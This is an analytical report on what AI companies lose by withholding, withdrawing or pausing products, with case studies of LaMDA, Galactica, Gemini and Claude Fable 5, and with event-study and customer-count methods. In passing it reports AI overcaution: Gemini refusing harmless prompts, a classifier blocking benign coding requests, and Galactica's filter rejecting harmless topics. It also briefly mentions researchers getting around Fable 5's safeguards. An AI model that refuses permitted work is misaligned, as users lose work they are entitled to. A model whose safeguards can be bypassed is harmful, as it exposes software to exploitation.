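# What it costs AI firms to withdraw or pause their products

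## The cases and how their costs can be measured

AI companies have several times held back, withdrawn or paused a product while their competitors kept selling theirs. Some did so because of faulty output, others because of security concerns, and in one case the US government ordered it. These cases are the closest thing to evidence of what a firm would lose in a unilateral shutdown, where it switches off all the AI systems it has on the market while its rivals keep theirs running. No leading AI company has ever done that. The actual cases were smaller and differ considerably from one another.

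### From an unreleased chatbot to a halted training run

The mildest case is a firm holding back a product before release. Google had capable chatbots running inside the company from 2020 but did not release one to the public until 2023.

Pulling a demo goes a little further, since people have already tried it, though nobody has paid for it. In November 2022 Meta put online a demo of Galactica, a language model for science trained on data including 48 million scientific papers, and took it down three days later. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts that the takedown followed an outcry over text that sounded plausible but was factually wrong. Meta called it a pause, and Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quotes the company's assurance that researchers could still have the models.

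A firm can also switch off one feature and keep the rest of the product running. Google did this in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search and the company's other products, and promised to turn the feature back on after extensive testing.

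Suspending a flagship model is a much larger event. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available only to selected partners. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and the model returned on 1 July.

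The remaining kinds of stop concern products that no customer has bought yet. A firm can cancel a planned release, as OpenAI did with its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report of September 2026. It can also pause training, the long computation that produces the next model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through rewards for good results on tasks.

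| Firm | Date | What stopped | For how long | Who decided | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | From 2020 | Public release of its chatbots | About three years | Google | Search and all other products |
| Meta | 17 November 2022 | Galactica demo | For good | Meta | The models, for researchers |
| Google | 22 February 2024 | Gemini's images of people | About six months | Google | The rest of Gemini; Search |
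| Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | All other Claude models |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | OpenAI | Models already released |
| OpenAI | August and September 2026 | Training of its newest models | Two weeks, then an open-ended pause | OpenAI | Models already released |
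| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Riskier parts of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic | Models already released |

The last column is the most important. In every case, the firm kept selling nearly all its other products, so a customer who lost one could usually switch to another from the same firm.

### Five things a firm can lose

Google's unreleased chatbots are the test of whether a firm that holds a product back loses the users who try the first product of its kind and stay with it. Galactica is the test of damage to reputation, because Meta had no sales of it to lose. The Gemini pause is the best case for measuring the effect on market value, because it happened publicly at a listed company. Fable 5 is the best case for measuring the loss of customers, who can switch to another supplier. The training pauses help measure how many weeks a firm's next model is delayed while its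 rivals carry on.

These losses overlap, so adding them up would count some of them twice. In principle, a share price already reflects investors' expectations about lost users, lost customers and late products.

### Compared with what?

The cost of withdrawing or pausing a product is the difference between what happened to the firm and what would have happened if it had kept the product available. Only the first is on record, so the second has to be estimated.

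A pause can cost a company sales even while its sales grow. If they ran at $50 billion a year before the pause and $55 billion a year some weeks after it, but would otherwise have reached $57 billion, the pause cost $2 billion a year. Comparing sales before and after can also overstate the cost, because a company that was already losing customers will show a fall that the pause didn't cause. This is a risk in Anthropic's case. Weeks before the suspension, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) listed outages, rate limits and rising costs as reasons why Anthropic might lose ground.

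The counterfactual should also account for rivals. The cleanest test would be one firm stopping while the others sell freely. June 2026 was not quite such a case, because Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit the rollout of its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Another factor is the flaw that caused the stop. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that Google admitted on a Wednesday that Gemini's image feature was "missing the mark", announced the pause on Thursday and gave a longer explanation on Friday. Two of those three announcements were mainly about the flaw. Raghavan traced it to tuning that made Gemini show a range of people even when the request plainly ruled that out, and to the model becoming so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

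The cost of the pause itself is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Google had kept Gemini running with the fault, still producing the images that had started the row. Compared with that alternative, the pause may well have saved Google money. A comparison with a Gemini that had worked properly would instead measure the combined cost of shipping a bad feature and then pausing it.

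The Fable 5 case comes closer to showing what a stop costs when the product works. The government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said its own tests showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, customers lost a working product, and the stop had little to do with quality. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, although it also reported that testers from the US Department of Commerce rated its safeguards as extraordinarily strong.

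Other factors make this case hard to interpret. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for many customers to build their work around it, so its suspension is probably a poor guide to the effects of losing a model that people have used for a year. It also returned slightly changed, because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic conceded that the classifier would block harmless coding requests more often than before. From 8 July, subscribers on most paid plans needed usage credits to keep using the model. Someone who gave up on Fable 5 in mid-July could have been reacting to the suspension, the classifier or the credit requirement.

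### Share prices and the event study

For market value, economists have a standard tool. An event study estimates what a piece of news did to a share price by first estimating how the price would have moved anyway. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the abnormal return as the share's actual return minus its normal return, which is the return to be expected without taking the event into account. The usual way to get the normal return is the market model:

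normal return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average drift on days when the market stands still. The analyst estimates both from a stretch of earlier trading, for instance the 120 days before the event, and leaves the event itself out so that it cannot distort the benchmark. Over a single day α is close to zero for most shares, which gives the short version:

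abnormal return ≈ share's return − β × market return

A share with a β of 1.2 should rise by 0.6% on a day when the market rises by 0.5%. If it falls by 2.4% instead, the abnormal return is −3.0%, which is an abnormal loss of $30 billion for a firm with a market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) of $1 trillion.

Whether an abnormal return of −3.0% is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves from day to day. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, a primer in the Texas Law Review, explains the customary test. If abnormal returns follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. If their standard deviation is 1.5%, the share's return must differ from its expected return by more than 2.94 percentage points to count as unusual. The hypothetical share above narrowly meets that threshold.

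That threshold is a serious handicap when a study covers only one firm on one day. Academic event studies usually average over many firms, so that unrelated news largely cancels out, but this doesn't happen with a single firm. Alon Brav, a finance professor at Duke University, and the lawyer J. B. Heaton estimated in *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) that among the largest tenth of firms in 2014, news had to shift market capitalisation by nearly $900 million on average before a one-firm study could detect it. Today's technology giants are far bigger than the average firm in that group. At a threshold of 2.94 points, a company worth $1 trillion could lose $29 billion without the test detecting it. So a statistically insignificant fall after a pause is very weak evidence that the pause cost the firm little.

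A fall that does pass the test is likely to overstate the effect of the news. Brav and Heaton call this an upward bias in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*. If the true effect is −2.0% and only falls of 2.94% or more pass the test, the analyst finds an effect only when unrelated selling has made the fall larger. Something similar probably happens when people choose which AI pauses to discuss, since they remember the ones followed by a dramatic drop.

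Better statistics can fix part of this problem. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* examined share data from 2000 to 2007 and found that the standard test produces many false alarms and misses many effects. The paper proposes a test that does not assume a normal distribution and compares the day's abnormal return with the share's earlier abnormal returns.

However, no test of this kind can separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of a pause when investors learn of both at once. The Texas Law Review primer calls such news "bundled" and says event studies are unlikely to separate its parts. In Brav and Heaton's example, a 4.0% fall might combine 2.5 points from the event with 1.5 from something else, or it might be a 5.0-point fall from the event, partly offset by an unrelated one-point rise. For this reason *Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, treats abnormal returns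 as a description of how a price moved against a benchmark, and says that interpreting them as the effect of the event requires further assumptions.

The method also requires publicly traded shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had them when they withdrew or paused their products, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private.

### Counting customers

The most useful public figures on business customers come from Ramp, an American firm that issues company cards and pays invoices for its clients. Ramp (2026) draws on more than 85,000 US businesses for its monthly AI index and counts a business as a customer of an AI supplier if it paid that supplier anything during the month. Most of Ramp's payment volume comes from invoices, so the data cover much more than card purchases.

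The index misses free tools and employees who use personal accounts at work. Its sample is also skewed because Ramp's clients are more likely than other firms to adopt AI, a criticism that Ramp (2025) called fair when it launched the index. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares the index with an official survey. In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's clients paid for AI, whereas the US Census Bureau found that 19.8% of businesses used it in the period to 3 May. The two sources measure different things in different populations, so both could be right. Benaich adds that a firm may pay for a product that nobody uses.

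The bigger weakness for measuring a suspension is that the count records only whether a business paid a supplier, not how much. The whole suspension fell within June 2026, and a business that paid Anthropic one dollar that month counts fully, whether it spent the dollar on Fable 5, an older Claude model or a subscription it stopped using on the 12th. Many businesses also pay more than one supplier. In September 2026, 43.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 55.9% paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.5% paid both. A business that pays both could move most of its work from Claude to ChatGPT without changing either percentage.

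On 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale, Ramp (2026) announced changes to how it tracks AI suppliers, so a jump between the May and June figures could come from the new method rather than the launch.

Ramp now also publishes weekly figures on tokens, the units of text by which suppliers bill for the use of their models. Unlike the yes-or-no count, these figures show how much of the buying goes to each supplier. They cover only clients that use one particular Ramp service, and Ramp warns that they are not representative of all the AI spending it sees. Spending also depends on price, not just use. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, OpenAI's share of token spending fell by 9.0 percentage points, but its share of tokens fell by only 3.1, because its average price per million tokens had dropped by 42.4%.

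A second source of token counts is OpenRouter, a gateway that lets software developers use many suppliers' models through a single connection. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used its records to study 100 trillion tokens. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in a work of the same title, reported that it served more than five million developers and offered over 300 models. Developers on a gateway can change supplier with as little as an edit to the model's name in a program, so a shift away from a suspended model should show up quickly in its token counts.

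Developers who use a gateway like OpenRouter can change suppliers with unusually little money, time or trouble, and many of them shop on price, so a cheap new model can take a large share within weeks. The gateway's data also leave out chat subscriptions and contracts made directly with Anthropic or OpenAI. Tokens are not a uniform measure of work either, since a model that reasons at length before answering may use several times as many on the same question. OpenRouter's shares will tend to overstate how fast ordinary customers leave, and Ramp's monthly count will tend to understate it, so the rate for a typical business probably lies between the two.

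### Revenue and time

Run rates are the crudest measure in use. A run rate scales recent revenue, often a single month's, up to a year. Revenue of $5 billion in one month becomes a run rate of $60 billion, even if the firm took in half that over the past twelve months. Private companies do not have to publish quarterly accounts, and many of the reported figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from unnamed sources, months apart and with no definition of revenue. Scaling also magnifies one-off changes, so a $100 million dip in a single month appears as a $1.2 billion fall in the run rate, but when sales are growing fast the next figure may show no dip at all.

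There is no index of development time. The most obvious measure, the number of days a training run was paused, can overstate or understate the delay to the next model. A two-week pause may delay that model by less than two weeks, because the laboratory can give the paused run's computers and staff to another run, or by more if the engineers have to rebuild their safeguards before they restart.

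## What Google lost by holding back its chatbots before ChatGPT

A firm that holds back a product has no existing customers to lose, but it can lose potential ones to a rival that launches first. People curious about a new kind of product try whichever one is available. Those who like it learn how to get good results from it, build up a history in it, and may pay for it or recommend it to friends. This raises their switching cost, the money, time and trouble it takes to move to another supplier. A firm that launches a year later has to offer something clearly better, because these users have no reason to switch to a product that is only as good.

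Releasing a product late can also help a firm. The first firm to release a technology takes the blame for its early faults, and later firms can see what people use it for. In February 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, reminded staff by email that some of Google's most successful products hadn't been first to market. Google had kept a capable chatbot to itself since 2020, and the much smaller OpenAI had just become famous with ChatGPT.

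### The chatbot that stayed inside Google

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, started a side project to build a program that could converse convincingly. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes what followed, drawing largely on people familiar with the work. De Freitas and his colleagues called the chatbot Meena and, according to a 2020 Google research paper, trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. The team wanted to let outsiders try it, at least in a limited form. Google's leadership refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020.

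Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the neural-network design used by ChatGPT and most of its rivals. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open it to outside researchers, to build it into Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users, and finally to put a demo online. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demo. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Its Character.AI service came out in 2022 and lets people create and talk to chatbots modelled on figures such as Socrates.

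Google showed LaMDA in public at its annual conference in May 2021, where Pichai played two recorded conversations in which the chatbot answered questions as if it were Pluto and a paper aeroplane. A year later the company considered releasing a version, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped the idea when his claim caused a dispute inside the company. Google rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient and fired him. According to Fortune (2022), the company told reporters that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews and that Google was taking a "restrained, careful approach".

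From August 2022 the public could try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in structured scenarios. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* contrasts this with open-ended conversation, which OpenAI offered three months later.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users within a week (Carpenter, 2022, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*). At a Google all-hands meeting that December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, so the company was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.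 Pichai made the same argument, and both said more AI products were on the way.

Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that month, based on a memo and an audio recording, that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had interrupted the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products until a conference planned for May. By January the company intended to unveil more than 20 products during 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The delay therefore also took staff away from their other work, a loss that user counts and share prices don't measure.

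On Monday 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that a group of "trusted testers" would get it first and the public some weeks later. On Tuesday Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, presented a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. On Wednesday Google held its own event in Paris.

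Shortly before that event, Reuters found a mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard. Asked which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries might interest a nine-year-old, Bard said, among other things, that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope had taken them in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, 8 February, according to the Reuters story in Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023).

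Accounts of the fall in Alphabet's shares after the chatbot's demo ad usually put it at 9%, including Olson's (2023) *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. Reuters wrote that the shares fell by "as much as" 9% during trading, so 9% was the day's low point and the loss at the close was probably a little smaller. Two months earlier, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* had put Alphabet's value at $1.2 trillion, and $100 billion is about 8% of that.

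Neither figure is an abnormal return, and investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once. They learned of the factual error and watched a presentation that didn't explain how or when Google would build Bard into its search engine. They also had a day to think about Microsoft's announcement, which probably helps explain why Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% while Alphabet's fell.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, linked the error to the delay. In his view, Google had neglected to put its AI into search, then made an embarrassing mistake because it was rushing to catch up. If he was right, part of the $100 billion loss resulted from the years of holding back. But investors had known since December that Google was behind, and Alphabet's shares had still gained 15% between New Year and that Wednesday. On 8 February, investors mainly saw new evidence that Google might do badly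 now that it had decided to compete. The episode is therefore better evidence of the cost of a botched launch than of the cost of waiting.

### Why Google waited

How much Google lost depends on why it delayed. If LaMDA was unfit for the public in 2021, holding it back may have saved Google from a scandal. If it was fit for release and Google was protecting its advertising revenue, the company gave up early chatbot users for some extra years of search income undisturbed by chatbots.

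Of the explanations for Google's delay, fear for its reputation has the best contemporary support. Dean and Pichai gave their own staff this reason, and it fits the grounds on which Google refused the Meena team in 2020. Nemade told TheWrap that Google thinks hard about what could damage its reputation and leans towards caution. Google also had the precedents of Microsoft, which withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler, and Meta, which withdrew Galactica less than two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Google had its own public rows too. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google denied, and the Lemoine affair followed in 2022. According to Fox Business's sources, these episodes left executives wary of public AI demos.

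Still, executives who have to explain to worried employees why a competitor released a chatbot first will naturally prefer to cite caution over other reasons. Another possible reason was that chatbots threatened Google's advertising revenue. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, most of it from people clicking on links beside search results. A chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less to click on. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who had founded a rival start-up, told Grant and Metz that Google had "a business model issue", since users who always got a perfect answer would ignore the advertisements.

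Most of the people who said Google held back its chatbots to protect search advertising were outsiders reasoning from its incentives. The main inside testimony comes from unnamed current and former Google employees cited by Fox Business, who said executives worried about the advertising business as well as about reputation. In that account, though, executives gave safety and fairness as their reasons for refusing, never advertising. That doesn't rule out advertising as a motive, because a manager worried about it could have raised a safety objection instead.

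Recent results at least show that the worry was reasonable. The Tech Portal's *Google-parent Alphabet sees nearly $500Bn AI-led market cap wipeout* (2026) reports that Google has told investors that AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of its search engine, earns less per query than ordinary search.

In April 2026 Pichai gave a third account, on a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, which the marketing news site PPC Land summarized in detail. He said Google had conceived the product that became ChatGPT, but that the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that years of measuring search quality had given the company a stricter standard for releases. He also said the model had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).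 In that method, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further, which makes it more accurate and less likely to produce abuse.

It suited Pichai to remember the delay as a matter of high standards, but Google had made a similar claim in early 2023, when a spokesman told reporters that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use. People who had used tools built on LaMDA said at the time that these sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Bard's telescope error also suggests that the technology wasn't ready.

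On the other side, TheWrap called LaMDA a more capable chatbot than ChatGPT, and Lemoine told the site that LaMDA would easily beat its rival. Both camps may have been right, since a chatbot can be capable without being reliable. But ChatGPT also invented facts and people rushed to use it anyway, so Google's standard was evidently higher than that of most users.

Google also changed its standard for release. When it launched Bard, it said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. LaMDA may have improved between December and February, but the bigger change was that a competitor was now on the market, so Google had more to lose by waiting. This is evidence against the explanation that Google held LaMDA back only because of its quality, but it fits the explanations based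 on reputation and advertising about equally well. Once millions of people had seen ChatGPT make things up, a mistake by Google would shock them less, and once a chatbot was drawing queries away from search, keeping LaMDA private no longer protected Google's advertising.

Quality and reputation were most likely a single reason for holding back, since LaMDA's faults mattered mainly because they would have appeared under Google's name. Google's advertising business probably made it easier to wait.

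### The users and the researchers Google lost

OpenAI announces weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google announces monthly users of its Gemini app, Bard's successor. The ChatGPT figures below come from OpenAI's announcements. The Gemini figures come from 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025), Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* and Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). 9to5Google took the first two Gemini figures from court documents.

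| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | – |
| October 2024 | – | 90 million |
| February and March 2025 | 400 million (February) | 350 million (March) |
| October 2025 | 800 million | over 650 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 750 million |
| July 2026 | – | 950 million |
| October 2026 | – | 1 billion (period not stated) |

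In the autumn of 2024, about 20 months after Google announced Bard, ChatGPT had more than twice as many weekly users as Gemini had monthly users. ChatGPT's real lead was wider than the table suggests, because a monthly count includes everyone who used the app in any week of that month and is usually much larger than a weekly count. This lead is the clearest sign that Google lost the first wave of users and did not win them back quickly.

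Since then Gemini has grown faster than ChatGPT. By February 2026 ChatGPT's weekly count was only about 1.2 times Gemini's monthly count. If the share of monthly users who return each week stayed roughly the same for both apps, Google closed much of the relative gap in 16 months. The absolute gap between the two counts grew from 110 million in 2024 to 150 million.

Holding back caused only part of this gap. Some of ChatGPT's users would have preferred it even if LaMDA had come out first. Many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, so a user gained by one is not necessarily lost by the other.

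The loss of De Freitas and Shazeer has a clearer cause. They told colleagues they were frustrated that they couldn't release their chatbot to the public, and Shazeer later said in an interview that they had concluded they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In August 2024 Google brought both men back in a deal that also gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Google had paid about $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

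The $2.7 billion price is a poor measure of what Google lost through the departure. It is partly an overstatement, because the money also bought the licence and paid out Character.AI's investors. But it doesn't account for the almost three years in which two of the people who knew most about chatbots worked for someone else, including the months when Google was rushing to put Bard together. The price was less than 1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue of nearly $283 billion.

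### How far Google has recovered

By 2026 few people still described Google as a company that had missed the AI boom. Pichai dates the change to the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025, when outsiders began to accept that Google's models were among the best. On 30 November 2026 Alphabet's shares rose by 7.35%, partly because an American investment bank had concluded that the newest model, Gemini Neon, put Google back at the top of the field. *Alphabet Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report, also attributes the rise to a hint that Google wanted to rent more computing power and to investors' general return to AI shares. The bank's conclusion is an opinion, and leaderboards change within weeks.

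Google's AI also reaches many people who never open the Gemini app. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users in May 2026, and more than 2.5 billion people a month saw AI Overviews, the written summaries above ordinary search results.

Google's search business kept growing throughout. Pichai told investors on the *Q4 earnings call* that Alphabet's annual revenue had passed $400 billion for the first time in 2025 and that search revenue had risen 17% in the last quarter. Search revenue grew 19% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when it reached $63.35 billion. With 17% growth, third-quarter search revenue would have been about $2.8 billion higher.

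Analysts and the company disagree about what caused that slowdown. The newsletter writer Tae Kim said "the secular decline of Google Search has begun". Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, called exchange rates the largest single cause. He also cited a change in EU customs rules that hurt some Asian advertisers and the football World Cup, which had pulled advertising forward into the second quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Is Google Losing Search Momentum To AI?* reports both views. Schindler did concede that AI Mode carries fewer advertisements and makes less money.

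If AI Mode is part of the reason, the lost revenue is a cost of having released a chatbot, and Google would probably have lost it sooner if it had released LaMDA in 2021. If the delay had caused the loss, people would be taking their questions to ChatGPT and searching less. Google says the number of queries is instead growing faster than at any time in the past five years. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many more queries there would have been without ChatGPT.

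Alphabet's market value followed a similar pattern, with much larger swings. In the spring and summer of 2025 the shares traded near $150, and Pichai remembers the prevailing view as "Search is cooked". By 13 May 2026 the shares had reached a record of $402.62. On 29 October 2026, the day after the third-quarter results, Alphabet lost 12.6% of its value, or $505 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Alphabet Gets Kicked Out of the $4 Trillion Club* (2026). In dollars, that was about five times the Bard loss. It was the company's worst day on the stock market in both dollar and percentage terms.

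Chatbots were only one of investors' concerns that day. Profit was well below expectations, mainly because of an unrealised loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX. Free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was minus $9.1 billion because the company spent $51.4 billion in three months, largely on data centres and chips. Investors also worried about slowing search growth, and IBTimes Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* quotes an analyst who expected pessimists to call it the first quarter in which AI seriously hurt search.

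On 20 November Alphabet was worth about $3.44 trillion, according to *Alphabet-Aktie*, another German report, and its shares were at their lowest in a year. It was still worth almost three times as much as in December 2022, when its value was $1.2 trillion. By 30 November the share price had recovered to $295.16, some 27% below the May record. The delay did not keep the company from becoming far more valuable, but part of that rise came from the AI boom, which lifted other technology companies too, so it doesn't show that the delay cost Google little.

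### Was the delay to blame, and could another firm have recovered?

Google's delay explains only part of the gap in the table, even though ChatGPT got a long head start and kept its lead. Being early was not enough to succeed. Character.AI came from the same engineers and similar technology and reached the public in 2022, but it never became the default chatbot. AI Test Kitchen opened to users three months before ChatGPT and made little impression, though its narrow format was surely part of the reason. Poor execution also contributed to the gap, because Google's product was not very good when it was released. Bard began with a public error, and a year later Google had to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. An excellent chatbot released in March 2023 might have caught up much sooner.

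The timing of Gemini's growth also suggests that better models don't fully explain Google's recovery. The app grew from 90 million monthly users in October 2024 to 350 million in March 2025, before Gemini 2.5 had impressed experts and while most observers still thought Google was behind. Growth that fast probably owed a lot to distribution. Google can put its assistant in front of people who already use its search engine and Android phones, whereas a new company has to persuade each user to come. Popular features helped later, and Google credited its Nano Banana image tool with 23 million new users in September 2025.

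It also had the money to keep trying. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, and it planned to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion over the year. Google also had its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, which it announced in 2016. By 2026 it was on the seventh generation and selling them to others. A competitor without such chips has to buy or rent most of its computing power from outside suppliers, and Pichai describes the whole industry as short of supply.

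Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016. It recovered by investing some $10 billion in OpenAI, which let it show a chatbot in Bing a day after Google announced Bard.

A firm without Google's resources can safely hold back a product if nobody else is selling one. OpenAI initially kept GPT-2, an earlier language model, from the general public for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It was a small company with few of Google's advantages, but it still launched ChatGPT a few years later, before Google released a competing product. Google likewise lost few or no users through its caution before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, because nobody else was offering a similar product. It then took 68 days to announce a competitor and more than three years to approach ChatGPT's user numbers, even with the world's most popular search engine to help it.

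Character.AI is one example of how a smaller firm fared in the same market. Its founders had the technology early, released it before ChatGPT and attracted a loyal audience, but they had no search engine, no chips of their own and far less money than Google. They had left Google because it wouldn't release their chatbot, and less than three years later they were back there working on Gemini.

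## What Meta lost by withdrawing Galactica after three days

Google's executives feared that a flawed chatbot would damage the company's reputation. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a flawed language model, and met the kind of reaction Google's executives feared.

A firm that withdraws a flawed product can lose reputation in two ways. People may blame it for releasing the product, and they may also blame it for the withdrawal, because they wanted to keep using the product or because they see the withdrawal as an admission of failure. Only the second kind of damage counts as a penalty for withdrawing, so it matters whether Galactica's critics were angry about its release or its withdrawal.

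### The model and its faults

The team behind Galactica had come to Meta with Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to their software. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe training the model on 106 billion tokens of text, about 83% from 48 million scientific papers and most of the rest from computer code and reference works. Other language models of the time learned mainly from loosely filtered web pages, and the team hoped that carefully chosen text would produce a better model.

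Galactica outperformed other language models on some tests. It scored 68.2% on recalling scientific equations, against 49.0% for what was then the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that such models can hallucinate by blending pieces of information, but still expected language models to become the next interface through which people reach scientific knowledge.

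The public demo opened on 15 November and let anyone ask Galactica for a literature review, encyclopedia article or research paper on any subject, written in the style of the texts it had learned from. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), it made up papers, sometimes under the names of real researchers, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* (2022) lists more disturbing results, including papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass and of antisemitism. Meta's filter worked by topic, so it also rejected harmless questions about racism and AIDS.

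Galactica's citation errors in the demo were partly due to a setting. Ross Taylor, who led the research, told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the model's temperature for the demo. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and raising it improved the prose but made the citations worse. Taylor thinks this is why people concluded that the model couldn't cite at all.

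Meta closed the demo website on 17 November, but The Conversation noted that the code remained available for anyone to use. People with the right hardware and skills could still produce fake papers, though journalists could no longer try the model in a browser.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the criticism concerned Galactica's output and Meta's promises about it. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked the model about subjects he knew and found that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Silicon Republic (2022) reports that he feared such text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect. He praised the project's ambition but objected to the hype. MIT Technology Review called Meta's promotion of the model reckless and an "unforced error".

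In his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng supported the research but wished that Meta had assessed the likely harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He gave the team "kudos" for withdrawing it quickly.

Meta drew some new criticism for how it withdrew Galactica. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing" the demo, and added, "Happy?" He also approvingly linked to a post that blamed the critics for the loss of a useful demo. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) that Meta had made the decision and should take responsibility for it. Gelman thought the company's official statement, which thanked people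 for their feedback, was much more sensible, though he also thought it a pity that the demo had gone.

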